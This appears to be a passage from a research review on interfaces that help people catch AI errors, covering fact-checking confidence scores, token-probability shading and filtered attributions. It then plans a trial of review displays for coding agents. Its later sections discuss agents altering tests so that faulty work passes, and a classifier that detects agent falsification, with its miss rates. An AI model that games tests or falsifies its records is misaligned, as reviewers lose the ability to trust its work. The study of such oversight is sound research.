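A second AI system also checked each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that reached the most common verdict. This score comes from counting finished answers rather than reading activations or token probabilities, so it is not strictly a model internal, but it measures something similar, which is how strongly the model tends toward one verdict.

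The AI system judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the system was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore compared nine ways of helping people judge low-confidence sentences with giving no help, using about 72 people for each. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences.

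| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other published figures. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

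People still relied too much on wrong verdicts when they also saw the system's confidence score, with or without the reasoning. They did so even though every score on these sentences was 62% or lower, and the display described even 65% as "low". Paying people a bonus for accuracy did not reduce their overreliance on the reasoning and verdicts.

These results favour showing people material they can check. The selected evidence resembles what professional fact-checkers ask for, and people who saw it were more accurate than those who saw only a verdict and a confidence score (p = 0.043). However, the researchers chose what to show by dividing up the AI's output, not by studying fact-checkers. The evidence that it helped people more than no help at all is also weaker than p = 0.023 suggests, because with nine comparisons one such result could easily arise by chance.

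Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people made. The AI's verdict could be wrong because it accepted a false sentence or because it rejected a true one, so the table's two right-hand columns don't show how often people caught false sentences or how often they wrongly flagged true ones.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. When the AI judged the high-confidence sentences and unaided people decided the rest by majority vote, accuracy on the full set was 89.3%, versus 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also had the evidence. Some of the last gain may have come from practice, because the researchers opened that round to people who had taken part before. They also chose the 62% confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones.

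With practice, people without help judged 82.7% of the full set correctly in a later round, up from 75.1% in the first. In that later round, seeing evidence no longer made raters more accurate on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. Experienced code reviewers might respond to a display more like these practised raters than like the beginners.

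### A certainty score beside the evidence

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 208 non-experts using a real certainty score from an AI model. The model labelled eight claims true or false, and software calculated the score from the probabilities the model gave the two labels. Every participant saw the label and the score, and could open two evidence documents. One group also read an explanation of the label, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third had no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's label or do more research.

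Participants used 73.4% of the correct labels and 35.7% of the wrong ones. If choosing more research counts as rejecting a label, they caught 64.3% of the wrong labels and falsely rejected 26.6% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. Neither explanation significantly changed these choices.

The certainty score seemed to influence people, who used 62.6% of the high-certainty labels and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. But following the score could not help them, because the researchers had picked the claims so that half the labels at each level were wrong. There were only two claims for each combination of certainty and correctness, so the particular claims chosen may explain part of the difference in use.

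Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the certainty score in 31.0%. This fits the view that people prefer evidence, but because everybody had both, the experiment cannot show how many wrong labels they would have caught with only one. The explanations may have replaced some checking, since 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who had one.

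Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, come closer to isolating an internal signal. They asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI whose answers were wrong half the time. Everyone could open the AI's links and search the web. One group also saw red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability.

| Measure | Links and search | The same, plus shaded words |
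|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 48.3% | 42.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 0.9 | 1.0 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4%) but were no more accurate. They rejected fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. The shading seems to have made them more willing to accept answers, the opposite of what a warning should do. Perhaps the unshaded words looked safe. The questions were hard for people without medical training, so a doctor might have made better use of the shading.

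Two other groups saw confidence scores that the model wrote, either for the whole answer or for each step of its reasoning. People who saw a score for each step opened fewer links and searched the web less than people who saw no scores. This result is relevant to any display of confidence, even though written scores are not internals.

### Attributions that people have filtered

A display can also use people's judgments to decide which internal signals to show. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer, which was wrong for half the reviews. The display highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, according to an attribution method called LIME. For some participants, software trained on an earlier group's opinions greyed out highlighted words that people would probably consider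 irrelevant, such as "this".

People accepted 44.4% of the AI's wrong answers with the unfiltered highlights and 31.5% with the filtered ones, and their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. The published averages imply that they did not reject more right answers, with rates of 6.4% without the filter and 4.9% with it. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, therefore rose from 1.7 to 2.1.

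This is the best result for any display described here that uses an internal signal, but each group had only about 40 people. In an earlier experiment, Lai and colleagues asked each participant which words were relevant and found no significant gain in accuracy. All participants in that experiment judged the same 20 reviews, and two of them accounted for a large share of the mistakes. Neither experiment included people who saw the AI's answer without any highlights, so even the filtered highlights might be no better than none.

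Film reviews also suit this approach because the text contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge its tone. In the invoice case, a filter could remove distracting highlights from brackets and variable names, but it could not add the fact that British suppliers write the day first.

### How close each comparison comes

| Comparison | Content based on what people use | Signal from the model | Were errors counted? | Main obstacle |
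|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Code that six programmers had changed | Token probabilities | Only through tests passed | The edits nearly gave the answer away |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | Agreement among repeated answers | Through accuracy | The signal was not read from inside the model |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence documents | Certainty from token probabilities | Yes, if "more research" counts as rejection | Everyone had both |
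| Villavicencio and colleagues | Links and web search | Token probabilities | Yes | Nobody had the shading alone |
| Lai and colleagues | Opinions about which words matter | Attributions | Yes | Nobody worked without attributions |

Only Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people an internal signal and content based on human practice on separate occasions. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether adding an internal signal to sources helps, and Lai and colleagues tested whether human judgment improves an internal signal. Their results are compatible, because an unfiltered signal may distract people even if a filtered one helps.

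Participants in the five experiments read a short program, a sentence or a few paragraphs rather than an agent's trajectory, and most were not experts in the task. None of the experiments tested a display of activations, so the results apply more to token probabilities and attributions than to newer tools.

### Designing a fair trial

A fair trial would randomly assign experienced code reviewers to one of four displays:

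- the diff, the agent's description and the test results
- the same material plus a needs-based display derived from cognitive task analysis
- the same material plus an internals-based display
- the same material plus both

The fourth display matters because the two approaches might catch different faults. If reviewers did no better with both than with the needs-based display alone, the internal signal would add little they could use.

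Both design teams should have the same budget and screen space, and they should develop their displays on code that isn't used in the trial, to avoid the problem with the six colleagues. The internals team should be free to choose any signal, including a classifier trained on activations, because a display limited to token probabilities would be easy to beat. Before showing either display to anyone, the researchers should measure how well its content identifies faults.

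All reviewers should judge outputs from the same set of agent runs, including some with planted errors. Planting an error by editing a line after the agent has finished could bias the comparison, because the model didn't generate that line. Software might give the line an unusually low probability, which would make the internals-based display look better than it is. The trajectory would also have no step that produced the line, so a display built from the trajectory might expose the edit or fail.

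It would be better to plant a trap in the project before the agent starts. For the invoice task, the researchers could leave in an old test that the agent has an incentive to alter, run the agent many times, and keep some of the runs in which it alters the test. The agent would then have written the faulty code itself, so the record and activations would be genuine.

The trial also needs natural faults, because researchers may plant the kinds of fault that one display handles well. They could use hidden tests and a long independent examination to find faults in ordinary runs. They would still miss some faults, so they should recheck any output they had judged sound but several reviewers reject.

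A comparison of the two displays should include cases where each one is misleading. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports an experiment in which people inspected products for visible faults. Highlights in the right place cut their error rate from 32.7% to 1.9%, but misplaced highlights raised it from 29.3% to 54.1%. Averaged over all the cases, the highlights made no significant difference. Testing only accurate highlights would have overstated their benefit, and testing too many misplaced ones would have understated it, so the share of misleading cases should match how often each display is wrong in ordinary use.

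Every participant should have the same time limit for each output, including time spent reading the display. Otherwise a display could appear to help only because it kept people looking for longer. Five minutes might be reasonable for a small change. The researchers should also record when people finish early, since saving time is useful if people still catch as many problems.

False alarms need as much attention as detections. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a classifier designed to detect falsification by AI agents. It reads the activations of a separate open model that processes the agents' records. The classifier ranked very well, scoring 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With a threshold that gave false warnings on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs. At a 1% false-warning rate, it caught only 18.9%.

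Even a 2% false-warning rate per neutral turn may be too high for a long run. If a sound run had 30 neutral turns and the warnings were independent, the chance of at least one false warning would be about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). The trial should therefore count false warnings per output a reviewer judges rather than per step.

Researchers should count a catch only when the reviewer rejects the output and identifies the fault. They could separately record doubts that fall short of a rejection, much as Dong and colleagues recorded disagreement separately from changed ratings. Reviewers should practise with their display first and return for later sessions, because the benefit Jain and colleagues found disappeared with experience.

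### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of faulty outputs with one display and 60% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments of faulty outputs per display is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no results vary at each catch rate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trial of the requirements-and-assumptions display had 24 such judgments per display.

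One person's judgments are not independent, because a careful reviewer will tend to catch several faults and a careless one will miss several. If each reviewer judges m faulty outputs, the researchers should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a value of 0.20 when they planned their experiment, which gives these numbers:

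| Faulty outputs per reviewer | Judgments needed per display | Reviewers needed per display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 4 | 616 | 154 |
| 8 | 924 | 116 |
| 16 | 1,540 | 97 |

Comparing the four displays would take 464 reviewers if each judged eight faulty outputs. If each also judged 16 sound outputs, at up to five minutes per output, each reviewer would work for up to two hours and the trial would take up to 928 hours in total. Paying skilled reviewers for that time would be expensive, though the cost would be small for a company whose agents write most of its code.

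This may still be too few, because two good displays could easily differ by less than ten points. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 independent judgments per display. Detecting an increase in false alarms from 10% to 15% is a separate calculation and would take about 680 independent judgments of sound outputs per display.

The calculation also assumes that all faults are equally hard to catch. Catch rates varied widely between tasks in the silent-defect experiment, so the result of a trial with only eight faults could depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose. They could instead draw each reviewer's eight faults at random from a pool of 60 or more and allow for differences between faults in the analysis.

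The study could use fewer reviewers if each one first judged a few outputs with only the diff, the description and the test results, so that the analysis could adjust for differences in skill. Letting each reviewer use all four displays would reduce the number further, but it could spoil the comparison, because a reviewer who has learned from one display to look for altered tests will probably keep looking for them with the next.
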